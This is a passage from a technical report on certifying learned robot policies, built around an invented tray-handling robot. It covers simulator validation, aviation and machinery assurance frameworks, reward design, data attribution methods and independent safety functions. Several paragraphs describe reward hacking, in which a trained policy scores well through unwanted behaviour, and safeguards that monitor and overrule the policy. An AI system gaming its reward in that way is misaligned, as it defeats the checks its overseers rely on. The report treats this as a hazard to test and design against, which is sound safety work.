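- "Version A fails in less than 3.2% of tray movements" does not survive, and neither does any claim about heavy trays.

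The company could try to correct the failure rate using the paired trials. Let *s̄* be the failure rate in the large simulated set, and let *r*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ be 1 if paired trial *i* failed on the real robot and in the simulator respectively, and 0 otherwise. The corrected estimate, which statisticians call prediction-powered, is

*p̂* = *s̄* + (1/*n*) Σ(*r*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ).

For version A, this gives 2% + (16 − 4)/200 = 8%. If three of the four simulated failures in the paired trials also occurred on the real robot, the uncertainty is about 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.8 from the 200 real trials alone. The 10,000 simulated runs barely reduce the uncertainty because the simulator rarely predicts which real trials will fail.

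A better remedy is to measure how rims slip and add that behavior to the simulator. The company would have to validate the new version on fresh pairs, because it would have used the first 200 to find and fix the fault.

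## Policies trained by reinforcement learning without a fixed data set

Once its simulator includes slipping rims, the tray company could use it to train a better grip. For example, a small controller could take over from the VLA policy for up to four seconds at the end of each pickup. Fifty times a second, it would read the joint positions, the wrist force and the rim position estimated from the cameras, then move or squeeze the gripper. It would learn by reinforcement learning from two million scored attempts in the simulator, with no operator demonstrations of the grip.

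EASA's data objectives have little to apply to when a policy is trained without a fixed data set. The applicant is supposed to collect data under DM-01, label it under DM-02 and divide it into three sets under DM-06, but the controller's developers do none of this. Training generates up to 400 million time steps of experience, and many methods discard each batch after using it a few times.

### What takes the place of the data set

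Write *s* for the state of the simulated robot and tray, and *a* for an action. The probability of any particular attempt is

ρ(*s*₀) × Π π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where ρ is the distribution of starting conditions, π is the policy and *P* is the simulator's rule for what happens next. Developers set ρ and *P*, partly through domain randomisation. The policy changes after every update. How it changes depends on the reward function, a program that scores each moment, and on exploration, in which the policy tries actions other than the ones it currently rates best.

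If the developers double the penalty for dropping a tray, the policy's training experience changes even though the simulator stays the same. The policy becomes more cautious, so it encounters fewer slipping trays and gets less practice at recovering from a slip. The applicant therefore has to assure the process that generates the experience, including the simulator, the starting conditions, the reward, the exploration method and the earlier versions of the policy.

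These policies still depend on some ordinary data through their simulators. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent that British researchers trained in a digital twin of the London Area Control Centre, which draws on data from more than 20 million flights. The data objectives could apply to those flight records and to the friction measurements used in the tray simulator, because an error in either could affect every simulated attempt.

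### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning and call the result AMLAS-RL. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in unsafe zones. The six stages compare with the original as follows:

1. **Safety scoping.** This stage is unchanged. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
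2. **Safety requirements.** In AMLAS, developers translate system requirements into requirements for the component, such as a detector's acceptable rate of misses. A single action by a policy is hard to call safe or unsafe, so in AMLAS-RL the requirements concern sequences of actions and overlap with those for the whole system. Developers also flag any requirement that conflicts with the goal, because training may need a separate cost for violating it.
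3. **Data management.** The data requirements and the report justifying them remain, but three plans replace the three data sets. The developers write a training plan and an internal test plan. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers cannot see.
4. **Model learning.** The developers design the reward function, train one or more candidates and record the reward in the development log.
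5. **Verification.** This stage changes little, but the tests must measure more than the reward. They should look for reward hacking, in which a policy scores well through behaviour nobody wanted.
6. **Deployment.** The log of erroneous behaviour has to cover sequences of states. For example, the vehicle might have learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous for some loads.

AMLAS's four data properties still apply in the third stage, but their meanings change. Accuracy means that the simulator reproduces real dynamics, and completeness means that it covers the operating environment. Relevance is how well the simulated sensor readings match those of the deployed system. Balance depends on whether the training plan encourages the policy to explore and to revisit states where necessary.

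The test results in the vehicle example are less conclusive than they appear. The vehicle reached its goal in 60.8% of 500 random verification missions, which Imrie and colleagues count as a pass, and in 57.6% of 250 missions that began close to the obstacle, which they count as a failure. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 57% to 65% and 51% to 64%, so neither result establishes whether the true success rate is above or below the 60% threshold. The limit of 20 time steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the tests report only averages. The random missions averaged 15.5 steps, but many of them could have exceeded 20.

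Developers write the data requirements in stage 3, before they design the reward in stage 4, but the reward influences which states the policy explores. Imrie and colleagues leave this problem for future work. The tray company could address it by returning to stage 3 after training to check the states the controller visited.

### EASA, the Safety-Critical Systems Club and EUROCAE

EASA added reinforcement learning to its concept paper in Proposed Issue 03. According to mefby, assurance under that issue depends on the correctness, completeness and representativeness of the training data, scenarios or knowledge base, and on evidence that the model generalises. In reinforcement learning, scenarios are the natural counterpart of a data set, but a scenario for the grip controller can fix only the tray, the shelf and the starting position. Two controllers could train on identical scenarios and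 learn from very different experience because they act differently. The assurance evidence therefore needs to include a record of the states visited during training as well as the list of scenarios.

The guidance for the highest level of automation adds a safeguard. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes it as a separate system, with its own function and technology, that monitors the AI, can limit or overrule it, and warns the operator. On the tray robot, conventional software could monitor the wrist force and lower the tray when it starts to slip.

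EASA's proposed rules in NPA 2025-07 cover supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will extend the framework to reinforcement learning later.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) addressed the problem earlier and more briefly in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022). Objective ARC1-2 had referred to "training, test and verification data", which implied supervised learning, so SCSC reworded it to "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." The objective is in the section on fault tolerance, so it concerns the system around the policy as much as the policy itself. To meet it, the tray company needs to know which inputs the controller received in training, which again requires a log of visited states. SCSC leaves the method to the developer and does not yet regard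 its objectives as "proven through use".

EUROCAE plans to publish a gap analysis on reinforcement learning in June 2027, which should identify where ED-324 doesn't fit. The first issue of ED-324 covers only supervised models, so the company could not claim compliance for the grip controller until someone fills those gaps.

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024), a university proposal, gives more detail on what an assessor should examine. It divides the evidence among the algorithm, the environment, the agent, its actions, the hazards and later updates. The requirements accumulate over four levels, which depend on how critical the application is and how much authority the policy has. Simulated and real agents must be sufficiently similar, and the applicant must check whether a sequence of permitted actions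 could still lead to an undesirable state.

AMLAS-RL and the Delft proposal both call for giving the training environment much of the scrutiny that a data set would otherwise receive. The SCSC objective also covers what should happen when something is missing from that environment. The company still has to turn these ideas into pass/fail thresholds.

### Data requirements for the grip controller

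The table gives a counterpart for each main data requirement. The thresholds are invented, like the controller.

| Data requirement | Counterpart | Pass mark for the grip controller |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Ranges of the randomised parameters | Every ODD range, plus rim friction from 0.18 to 0.55; 59 newly measured rims all fall inside |
| Completeness | Logged visits to states | At least 10,000 time steps in each of 100 groups of states during the last quarter of training |
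| Representativeness | How often each condition occurs | Test results weighted to match the workshop log |
| Label accuracy | Review of the reward function | Reward and reviewers agree on 100 pairs of attempts, one safe and one unsafe |
| Traceability | Seeds, simulator version, reward program and starting weights | Another engineer reruns training with five seeds, and success rates differ by no more than 2 points |
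| Independence | Environments absent from training | A second physics engine, then 299 real grips of withheld trays without a drop |

Friction is not one of the ten ODD parameters, but it still needs a range in the simulator. If the company fixes that range first and then finds that the friction of 59 randomly chosen rims all falls within it, the company can say with 95% confidence that the same is true of at least 95% of such rims. This supports the range but not the simulator's friction model, which needs separate validation against paired real trials.

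The range also doesn't determine how often each value appears. The company might draw tray weights evenly, so that a fifth of the simulated trays weigh 4 to 5 kg although only 3% do in the workshop. That gives the controller more practice with difficult trays. The company then has to adjust the test results to match how often each tray weight occurs in the workshop, or the heavy trays will count nearly seven times as much as they should in the overall failure rate.

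#### Counting visits late in training

To check completeness, the company can define 100 groups by combining four contact states (free, seated, slipping and snagged) with five levels of weight and five of rim offset. The company can easily store a log of all 400 million time steps, which takes 64 GB if each step needs 40 four-byte numbers.

A count of time steps over the whole training run can mislead, however. Suppose the log has 900,000 time steps in which a heavy tray was slipping, but only 2,000 of them come from the last quarter of training, because early versions of the controller let trays slip constantly and later ones rarely did. Each update changes the weights, so the finished controller may have lost an earlier version's ability to recover from a slip.

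The developers can restore the missing practice by starting 5% of the last 500,000 attempts with the tray already slipping. If a fifth of those trays are heavy and each slip lasts at least ten time steps, this adds at least 50,000 time steps, or about 10,000 for each level of rim offset. Training in a state doesn't guarantee that the controller handles it well, so the company should also start some tests from these states.

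#### Reviewing the reward

A wrong label in a demonstration affects one recorded moment, but a mistake in the reward can affect all two million attempts. Suppose a successful grip earns 10 points, a drop costs 20 and each second costs 1. A fast grip that takes two seconds and drops 5% of trays has an average score of

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 − 2 = 6.5.

A careful grip that takes four seconds and drops 1% of trays scores 5.7. Training would therefore favour the higher-scoring controller, even though it drops five times as many trays. The careful grip scores higher only if the penalty for a drop exceeds 40 points, and a reviewer can calculate this threshold before training starts.

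Rewards can also measure the wrong thing. If the controller earns points for raising the near edge of a 25 cm tray by 5 cm, it could learn to lift only that edge. The tray would then tilt by 11.5°, beyond the 10° limit in DQR-5, and the parts might slide out.

Reviewers should run the reward program on recorded attempts as well as read its description. Imrie and colleagues' printed formula gives the reward as *r* − *c*, where *c* is −10 for a collision, which would add 10 points each time the vehicle hits the obstacle. The trained vehicle mostly avoided the obstacle, so the program probably had the right sign. For the grip controller, reviewers could watch 100 pairs of attempts without seeing the scores, choose the safer attempt in each pair, and then check that it earned more points.

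#### Seeds and unseen environments

A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers in a training run. Even with the same seed, retraining may not reproduce the weights exactly, so the company should archive both the weights and the training recipe. Repeating the training with other seeds shows how reliable the recipe is. If four runs produce controllers that hold the tray in 97% of simulated tests and a fifth produces one that holds it in only 81%, a controller from the first four may still be usable, but the company could not assume that the next retraining would go as well.

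Changing the random seeds does not make a test environment independent of the training environment. Imrie and colleagues' verification team placed the objects at random and wrote its own plan, but used the same simulator that the developers used for training. This is reasonable for an example that takes place entirely in simulation. For a real robot, any mistake in the simulator's contact forces would affect both training and testing. A second physics engine can expose some of these mistakes, but only real grips can reveal those caused by any simplification the two engines share. If the controller holds the tray in all of 299 real grips, and the grips are independent, the company can say with 95% confidence that the controller drops fewer than 1% of trays in the tested conditions.

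### Policies that improve on real robots

Many VLA policies now combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning. One of the best known is π*0.6, which Physical Intelligence introduced in November 2025. Its developers start with a policy trained on demonstrations and let it attempt tasks on real robots. People label each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second network, called a value function, learns to predict how many time steps remain before the task succeeds.

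The advantage is the actual progress minus the predicted progress. For example, if the value function predicts 300 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 200, the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +50. The developers label each action "better" or "worse" depending on whether its advantage is above a threshold, and train the policy on both kinds with the label as an extra input. When the robot is in use, they always set this input to "better". Physical Intelligence reported that this method more than doubled the rate at which robots completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

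Training on batches of experience collected by real robots is easier to assure than training in a simulator, because each batch is a finite data set. The company can store it, measure its coverage and check its labels. The batches also contain the policy's own mistakes, which operators' demonstrations lack. For each recording, the company needs to note which version of the policy produced it and when a person was in control.

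The marks on the actions are less reliable than the outcome labels because a network produced them. They also depend on what the developers chose to reward. A value function that predicts only time to success could mark a fast movement past someone's hand as a good action. The tray company would have to add a penalty for breaking the limits in DQR-5 and have reviewers check a sample of the marks. Exploration on a real robot is physically risky, so the separate stopping function must work before training starts, and people should stay out of reach.

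Adding reinforcement learning doesn't remove the restrictions on the backbone. Ramos Silva and Burke report that EASA's draft Issue 03 treats a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component if its user can't control how it was designed. Such a component can't go above assurance level D or contribute to any hazard worse than a slight degradation. It is unclear whether a policy like π*0.6 would still count as an off-the-shelf component after so much robot training.

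A company with several robots could retrain on a log of everything they do. Ten robots that each move 200 trays a day make 40,000 movements in 20 working days. At a failure rate of 8%, the company would have 3,200 failures to learn from, more than its original 3,000 demonstrations. But the log would mostly repeat the customers' ordinary work, and it would contain nothing about tasks that the robots' software blocks, such as picking up clear trays in dim light.

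### Learning during operation

EASA's Issue 02 covers only models that developers freeze before approval, so it excludes robots that update their weights during a shift. The restriction avoids an impractical amount of testing. If each robot in the fleet of ten learned separately every night, the company would have 300 different policies after 30 days. Testing each one in 600 trials of three minutes would take 9,000 hours, and each result would be out of date the next day.

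The restriction on learning in service probably still applies under Issue 03. EASA's announcement of the new issue doesn't mention learning in service, and adding reinforcement learning doesn't imply permission for it, since a developer can train a policy by trial and error and then freeze it. NPA 2025-07 would also bar learning in service, and 120magl's *Christmas Challenge* places that exclusion in the proposal's section on scope. The tray company should plan for frozen policies unless the final text allows something else.

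It can still use the fleet's experience by releasing a new frozen version at intervals:

1. All robots run version 1 with fixed weights and log their movements.
2. The company closes the log on a set date, stores it with hashes and checks it against the data quality requirements.
3. Developers train version 2 away from the robots. Starting each time from the same archived weights, as Physical Intelligence did with π*0.6, keeps the history simpler than adding each round to the last.
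4. The company freezes version 2 and runs sealed trials in rooms that no robot in the fleet has worked in.
5. One robot uses version 2 under closer supervision before the others receive it. Version 1 stays available in case the company has to go back.

Ribeiro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about step 4. They treat a retrained policy as a new model that needs certifying again in safety-critical uses, because retraining can change how the policy relates inputs to actions. Six hundred trials take about 30 hours of robot time, which a company could manage every month. Finding new test rooms every month would be harder, so a release every three or six months is more realistic.

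This approach responds more slowly to change. If gripper pads wear faster than expected, the robots will keep using a grip that suits newer pads until the next release. In the meantime, the company can replace the pads, lower the payload limit or stop the robots without changing the policy's weights.

A frozen controller can also adjust within limits. It might store the last second of force readings and squeeze harder when a rim starts to slip. This isn't learning during operation in the usual sense, because the weights don't change, but the tests must include different histories as well as different starting conditions. The company should also freeze stored settings such as the rescaling percentiles, because if the robot recalculated them every night, its movements could drift away from those tested.

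## Tracing a policy's failures to particular demonstrations

When the tray robot drops a tray, an assessor will want to know whether the training data caused it. In conventional software, an engineer can often trace a wrong output to a line of code. The nearest equivalent for a learned policy is data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour.

The company could use attribution to find which demonstrations to correct, instead of recording more at random. Attribution could also support the argument that the data is accurate. If 30 of the company's 3,000 demonstrations (1%) are wrong, the dataset might still pass a random check. But if all 30 show clear plastic trays in dim light, they could cause most of the failures in that condition. An investigation that starts from those failures is more likely to find the faulty demonstrations than a random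 check is.

The effect of a demonstration *z* is how much the policy's expected return would change if the company removed *z* and trained the policy again. The expected return *J*(θ) of a policy with weights θ is its average score when a success earns +1 and a failure −1, so a policy that succeeds 92% of the time has a *J* of 0.84.

### Four ways to estimate the effect

The direct method is to retrain the policy without demonstration *z* and repeat the trials. If fine-tuning takes ten hours, retraining once for each of the 3,000 demonstrations would take more than three years. If removing one demonstration raised the success rate from 92% to 92.1%, the company would also need about 1.1 million trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Retraining is therefore practical only for groups of demonstrations.

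Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating what would happen if training gave *z* slightly more weight. The effect on expected return, per unit of extra weight, is

−∇*J*(θ)ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*;θ).

- ℓ(*z*;θ) is the policy's training error on *z*. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, lists how that error changes as each weight increases.
- *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. Its inverse converts the push from *z* into a shift in the weights, which is smaller in directions where the other demonstrations hold the weights firmly in place.
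- ∇*J*(θ) lists how expected return changes with each weight. The ᵀ turns this list into a row, so the whole product is a single number.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error.

A positive result means that more weight on *z* would help. Removing one of *N* demonstrations amounts to changing its weight by −1/*N* (*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, 2023), so multiplying the result by −1/*N* estimates the effect of removal.

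Nobody can calculate ∇*J* directly for a real robot, because it depends on how trays and grippers behave. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate the influence from trials instead:

1. Run the policy and score each trial +1 or −1.
2. At each moment of a trial, estimate how extra weight on *z* would change the log-probability of the action the policy took.
3. Average these values over the trial, multiply by the trial's score, and average over all trials.

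A demonstration scores badly if it made the actions in failed trials more likely. For a single dropped tray, the second step can identify the demonstrations that made the robot's actions more likely, but not which of those actions caused the drop.

A datamodel treats training as a black box and predicts a policy's performance from the demonstrations used to train it. To build one, engineers train policies on many random subsets of the data, measure each policy's performance, and fit a score τ(*z*) to every demonstration *z* so that the scores in a subset add up to roughly that policy's performance. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj et al., 2025) adapts this method to robots. For larger policies, it replaces the repeated training runs with a calculation that differentiates through the training process. It measures performance by the policy's error on a few held-out demonstrations instead of running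 robot trials.

The method that needs the least computation is to convert images from the failed episode into embeddings and retrieve the most similar demonstrations. Similarity can be misleading, though. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for choosing 45 demonstrations to help a simulated robot put a book in the back compartment of a caddy. A retrieval method chose 23 demonstrations that were from the same scene but showed the book going into the front compartment. The paper's own method, PICKER, which compares the direction of the pretrained policy's errors as well as the similarity of the situations, chose four such demonstrations.

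### A policy with one weight

The methods are easier to compare on a policy that can be worked out by hand. Suppose its only weight, θ, is the distance in millimetres between the centre of a tray's rim and the point where the gripper closes. Four sound demonstrations have a distance of 0, and a faulty one has a distance of 10. If the error on each demonstration is ½(θ − *z*)², where *z* is its distance, training sets θ to the average, 2. Let expected return be *J* = 1 − 0.1θ² for small distances. The trained policy's expected return is then 0.6, or 80% success.

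Here *H* is 1 and ∇*J* is −0.2θ, or −0.4. The gradient ∇ℓ is θ − *z*, which is −8 for the faulty demonstration and 2 for each sound one.

| | Faulty demonstration | Each sound demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | −(−0.4)(1)(−8) = −3.2 | −(−0.4)(1)(2) = 0.8 |
| Estimated change in *J* on removal (influence × −1/5) | +0.64 | −0.16 |
| Datamodel's estimate of the same change | +0.375 | −0.25 |
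| Actual change after retraining | +0.40 | −0.225 |

Removing the faulty demonstration gives θ = 0 and *J* = 1, while removing one of the sound ones gives θ = 2.5 and *J* = 0.375. The datamodel comes from the five policies, each trained on four demonstrations. A score of 0.25 for each sound demonstration and −0.375 for the faulty one fits all five values of *J* exactly.

The influence function identifies the faulty demonstration but overstates the benefit of removing it, predicting an impossible *J* of 1.24. The datamodel's prediction is closer but required five training runs. Retrieval fails here because images can't separate the five recordings if they look alike, and comparing actions would point to the sound demonstrations, whose grips are only 2 mm from the policy's.

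### Finding the cause of a failure in robot experiments

Two of the CUPID experiments come closest to what an assessor needs. In the first, a Franka arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two-thirds of the demonstrations the arm slid the bin into place, and in the rest it lifted the bin. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked, and the policy failed every trial. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations. When the researchers retrained the policy on data selected using CUPID's scores, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

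In the second task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Horizontal pulls appeared more often with a white background in the demonstrations, and the policy had partly learned to choose by background. Filtering the data with CUPID raised its success rate from 44% to 84%. A rival method that compared successful and failed trials wrongly identified the stacked book as the cause of the failures because it was present in them. Each real-robot result comes from only 25 trials, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

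A general quality score would not have found either cause. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) introduced DemInf, which gives higher scores to demonstrations whose actions are varied overall but predictable from the situation. It doesn't use a policy or its failures to compute the scores. DemInf separated careful from careless operators well, and filtering with it raised success on simulated tasks by 5% to 10%. In the bin experiment, however, it gave lower scores to the lifting demonstrations, which were more varied, and the retrained policy kept sliding. DemInf can also give a high score to a long pause, because an arm that isn't moving is easy to predict.

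DataMIL scores how useful data is for a target task. It selected recordings from the Open X-Embodiment pool that improved a policy for a Tiago robot, although the pool contained no Tiago data. This is good evidence that the method can help choose extra training data, but it was not used to explain particular failures.

### Larger models in 2026

Newer studies apply similar methods to models of the size the tray company would use. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) applies a method called QoQ to GR00T N1. QoQ compares the gradient of each recorded moment with gradients from a few good demonstrations and keeps the closest match. On a banana-grasping task whose data included 40 failed attempts out of 100, a policy trained on QoQ's selection succeeded 86.7% of the time, against 56.7% for the best rival selection. On a cabinet task, the researchers also improved the policy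 by using 15 failed trials to lower the score of any demonstration that encouraged similar behaviour.

In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the influence of demonstrations on π0. On six real tasks, the policy succeeded in 68% of 150 trials after training on two-thirds of the demonstrations, selected by influence, compared with 60% after training on all of them and 50% when demonstrations were instead removed at random. The advantage over random removal is convincing, but the 8-point gain over the full data could be chance, since its uncertainty is about 11 points.

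*RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for faulty episodes in fine-tuning data for π0.5. While the policy trains, the method compares the gradient at each moment of an episode with gradients from checked demonstrations of similar situations. In simulation, the researchers corrupted 10% of episodes and measured how often RoboDrop and two other methods, DataMIL and QoQ, ranked a faulty episode below a sound one. When the actions were wrong, DataMIL and QoQ did so every time and RoboDrop did so 98.7% of the time. When images and actions were out of step, the rates were 68.6% for DataMIL, 61.6% for QoQ and 96.1% for RoboDrop. A method that detects wrong actions may therefore miss timing faults, which are common in pooled data. On four real tasks, filtering with RoboDrop raised the success rate from 35.0% to 67.5% over 80 trials.

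| Method | What it scores | Largest model scored | What retraining tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DemInf, Hejna and colleagues | General quality | None needed | Removing the lowest-scoring demonstrations |
| DataMIL, Dass and colleagues | Usefulness for a chosen task | Octo, under 100 million weights | Adding the selected data |
| CUPID, Agia and colleagues | Contribution to successes and failures | Diffusion policy, about 24 million | Removing or adding groups |
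| QoQ, Lee and colleagues | Agreement with good demonstrations; optionally, disagreement with failures | GR00T N1, about 2 billion | Keeping the highest-scoring demonstrations |
| ATHENA, Xu and colleagues | Contribution to successes and failures across tasks | π0, about 3 billion | Removing between a tenth and nine-tenths of the data |
| RoboDrop, Xu and colleagues | Agreement with checked demonstrations | π0.5, about 3 billion | Removing the lowest-scoring episodes |
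| PICKER, Jeong and colleagues | Usefulness for a chosen task | SmolVLA, about 450 million | Adding the selected data |

Retraining confirmed that the chosen groups mattered, but didn't test each demonstration's score. Rankings can also vary between runs. Jeong and colleagues repeated the selection of 45 demonstrations with different random seeds. For DataMIL, QoQ and RoboDrop, two selections by the same method typically shared only about 26 to 32 demonstrations. In the study's main test with a small policy, random selection gave 30.9% success, compared with 30.8% for DataMIL, 29.8% for QoQ, 33.4% for RoboDrop and 35.3% for PICKER. Jeong and colleagues developed PICKER themselves, but their comparison is still a reason to doubt that a method will work equally well on new data.

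### How far to trust an influence score

Influence functions assume that training has reached a single best set of weights and that removing an example changes little. Deep networks violate the first assumption. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reported fairly accurate estimates for shallow networks but frequent errors for deep and wide ones. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined such tests and suggested that the validation procedures may cause some of the apparent fragility.

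*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) offers a more useful defence. It shows that although the estimates often match retraining poorly, they approximate the effect of changing the data while keeping the new policy close to the old one. That quantity can still identify mislabelled examples. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) concludes more narrowly that the estimates predict the effect of briefly fine-tuning on changed data, and that their accuracy fades as training continues. The company can therefore use the scores to decide which recordings to inspect, but it can't report them as the change in failure rate that removing those recordings would cause.

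Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. For a model with three billion weights, *H* would have 9 × 10¹⁸ entries, so methods for large models avoid calculating it in full. QoQ leaves *H* out, and ATHENA compresses the gradients, which reduced the calculation for 560,500 recorded moments from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. The company could also score its data with a smaller policy. Data that CUPID chose using small policies also improved π0, probably because some faults, such as an unreliable grip, would harm any policy.

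The choice of reference demonstrations can introduce bias. In one RoboDrop test, all ten references approached an object from the right. The method kept 35 of 37 good demonstrations from the front but only 10 of 17 from the left. If the tray company's references all used one grip, the method might discard demonstrations of another grip that works equally well.

### When no demonstration is to blame

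A ranking of demonstrations always puts one last, even if the problem is missing data. *LEAF* (2026) reports that, in the failures it inspected, its fine-tuned policies deviated slightly and then failed to recover, possibly because the demonstrations barely covered the resulting states. If no operator demonstrated how to recover a tray hanging from one corner, deleting demonstrations won't teach the policy to do it. The company has to measure coverage around the failure before it attributes the failure to particular demonstrations.

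Many demonstrations can also cause a failure together. Suppose 120 recordings show the same off-centre grip. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because the other 119 remain, yet removing all 120 could fix the problem. Adding up the 120 individual scores only approximates their combined effect, because each score estimates the effect of one recording with the others still in place. Dass and colleagues reduce the noise by scoring whole recordings or sections of them instead of single moments. The tray company could also score groups of recordings that share an operator, room, date or calibration file.

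Pretraining data is harder to trace because the company can't calculate a gradient for a recording it doesn't have. Xu and colleagues leave pretraining outside ATHENA's scope and caution that estimates from fine-tuning may not transfer to it. The policy's developer could search the pooled robot data on the company's behalf, but probably not the web data used to train the backbone. If the arm makes a movement that resembles none of the 3,000 demonstrations, and the original policy makes it too, pretraining is a plausible cause. The company can then block the movement in software or record demonstrations that counteract it, without knowing which recording caused it.

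### Investigating a dropped tray

Suppose the robot drops a deep steel tray weighing 4.5 kg in one of the company's practice rooms. The company can investigate the failure there without using the sealed test set. It should set its thresholds before it starts investigating. The numbers below are invented.

1. **Preserve the episode.** Save the images, forces, commands, policy, settings file and random seed. *Standard of proof:* the archived policy, given the recorded inputs, reproduces every command to within 1 mm.
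2. **Classify the failure.** Check the gripper pads, the calibration and the limits of the ODD. Three reviewers then independently choose the first stage that went wrong. *Standard of proof:* at least two agree, and no hardware fault explains the drop.
3. **Reproduce it.** Repeat the same conditions 20 times. *Standard of proof:* at least five trials fail in the same way. If none does, the failure could still occur in up to 14% of such trials, so the company keeps the case open.
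4. **Check for missing data.** Compare the moments before the drop with the demonstrations, as in the coverage check. *Standard of proof:* at least 20 demonstrations lie as close as is normal for successful trials. If fewer do, go to step 7 and record corrections.
5. **Look for suspects.** First test the scoring method by adding 20 demonstrations with a known grip fault and checking that at least 18 rank in the worst 5%. Remove them, then score the real data with three random seeds. *Standard of proof:* a group ranks badly all three times, and reviewers can see a fault in it. This is enough to justify an experiment, but it doesn't establish a cause.
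6. **Retrain without the group.** As a control, also retrain after removing an equally large random group with the same mix of trays and weights. Use three seeds for each, and test all six policies 20 times without telling the operators which is which. *Standard of proof:* removing the suspects gives fewer drops with every seed, and the total difference is too large to be chance.
7. **Correct the data.** Replace the faulty demonstrations or add the missing ones, then save a new version of the data set. *Standard of proof:* the data meets all eight DQRs, and the retrained policy passes new sealed trials.

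The second step will leave some failures unexplained. In *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026), 51 of 58 real-robot failures were clear enough to classify by stage. Reviewers can be fairly consistent when they classify failures. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), the majority view of three reviewers who didn't know the system's configuration matched the original label for 27 of 30 failures.

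If data is missing, *PACER* (2026) offers a practical way to record it. After each eligible failure or near miss in a disassembly task, an operator immediately took control and recorded a correction from that state. The tray company could do the same when a tray starts to slip, as long as nobody is within the robot's reach.

Suppose the fifth step identifies 120 suspect demonstrations in which one operator gripped the rim 3 cm off centre. None of these demonstrations broke a motion limit, and every tray arrived. In the sixth step, the control policies drop the tray in 27 of 60 trials, and the policies trained without the suspect demonstrations drop it in 9. The difference is 30 percentage points, with an uncertainty of about 15, so the company has good evidence that the off-centre grips contribute to these drops. Deleting the 120 demonstrations could leave too few with heavy trays to satisfy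 DQR-6, so operators record 120 replacements with a centred grip.

Even this result doesn't prove that the off-centre grips caused the original drop. The policies trained without them still dropped the tray a third as often, so perhaps one in three such drops would have happened anyway. The company can report that the faulty demonstrations probably caused about two-thirds of the drops in these conditions, and should investigate the rest separately.

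## Assuring a narrow safety function instead of the whole policy

Replacing bad demonstrations improves the tray robot's policy, but some failures will remain. The company could instead assume in its safety case that the policy might command any movement at any moment. A separate safety function would then have to protect people from harm, and only the learned part of that function, if it has one, would need learning assurance.

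### How the parts fit together

On the tray robot, the arrangement could work like this:

1. The VLA policy proposes the arm's next movement.
2. Conventional software enforces the speed and force limits in DQR-5, and keeps the gripper inside a fixed space around the rack and bench.
3. Sensors that the policy doesn't control look for people.
4. A safety controller on its own computer slows the arm when someone is within 1.5 m and stops it when someone is within 1 m. It also stops the arm if a sensor signal is late or missing.
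5. The arm stops with its brakes on and its gripper closed. When the area is clear, the policy starts from a new image instead of finishing an outdated chunk of actions.

The second step protects people only if safety-rated equipment enforces those limits. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level (PL) a to e, and PL d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Universal Robots reports that TÜV Rheinland certified its arms' safety functions to PL d, with two channels that monitor each other so that no single fault disables the protection. A company can therefore buy much of this architecture ready-made. *Safety certification for fenceless high speed industrial robot*, published by Rocking Robots, describes one such product, a "physical AI" robot with 47 safety functions certified to PL d.

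Retraining the policy leaves the evidence for the safety function intact, provided that the arm's speed limits, stopping time and appearance stay the same.

### When the detector has to be learned

The laser scanner on the robot's base covers only one horizontal plane. Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* gives the example of a scan at leg height that misses a crouching worker's head and torso. In the workshop, the scanner could miss a colleague reaching through a rack from the far side, because the rack hides their legs.

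A certified sensor that measures distance in three dimensions might solve this, and the company should try one first. But the arm works inside a rack full of trays. A sensor that reports any nearby object could stop it constantly, whereas a learned detector can distinguish a hand from a tray. Suppose the company mounts cameras above each rack to watch both sides. The detector must report a person early enough for the arm to stop, so the minimum distance is

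*d* = (*v*ₚ + *v*ᵣ)(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *e*.

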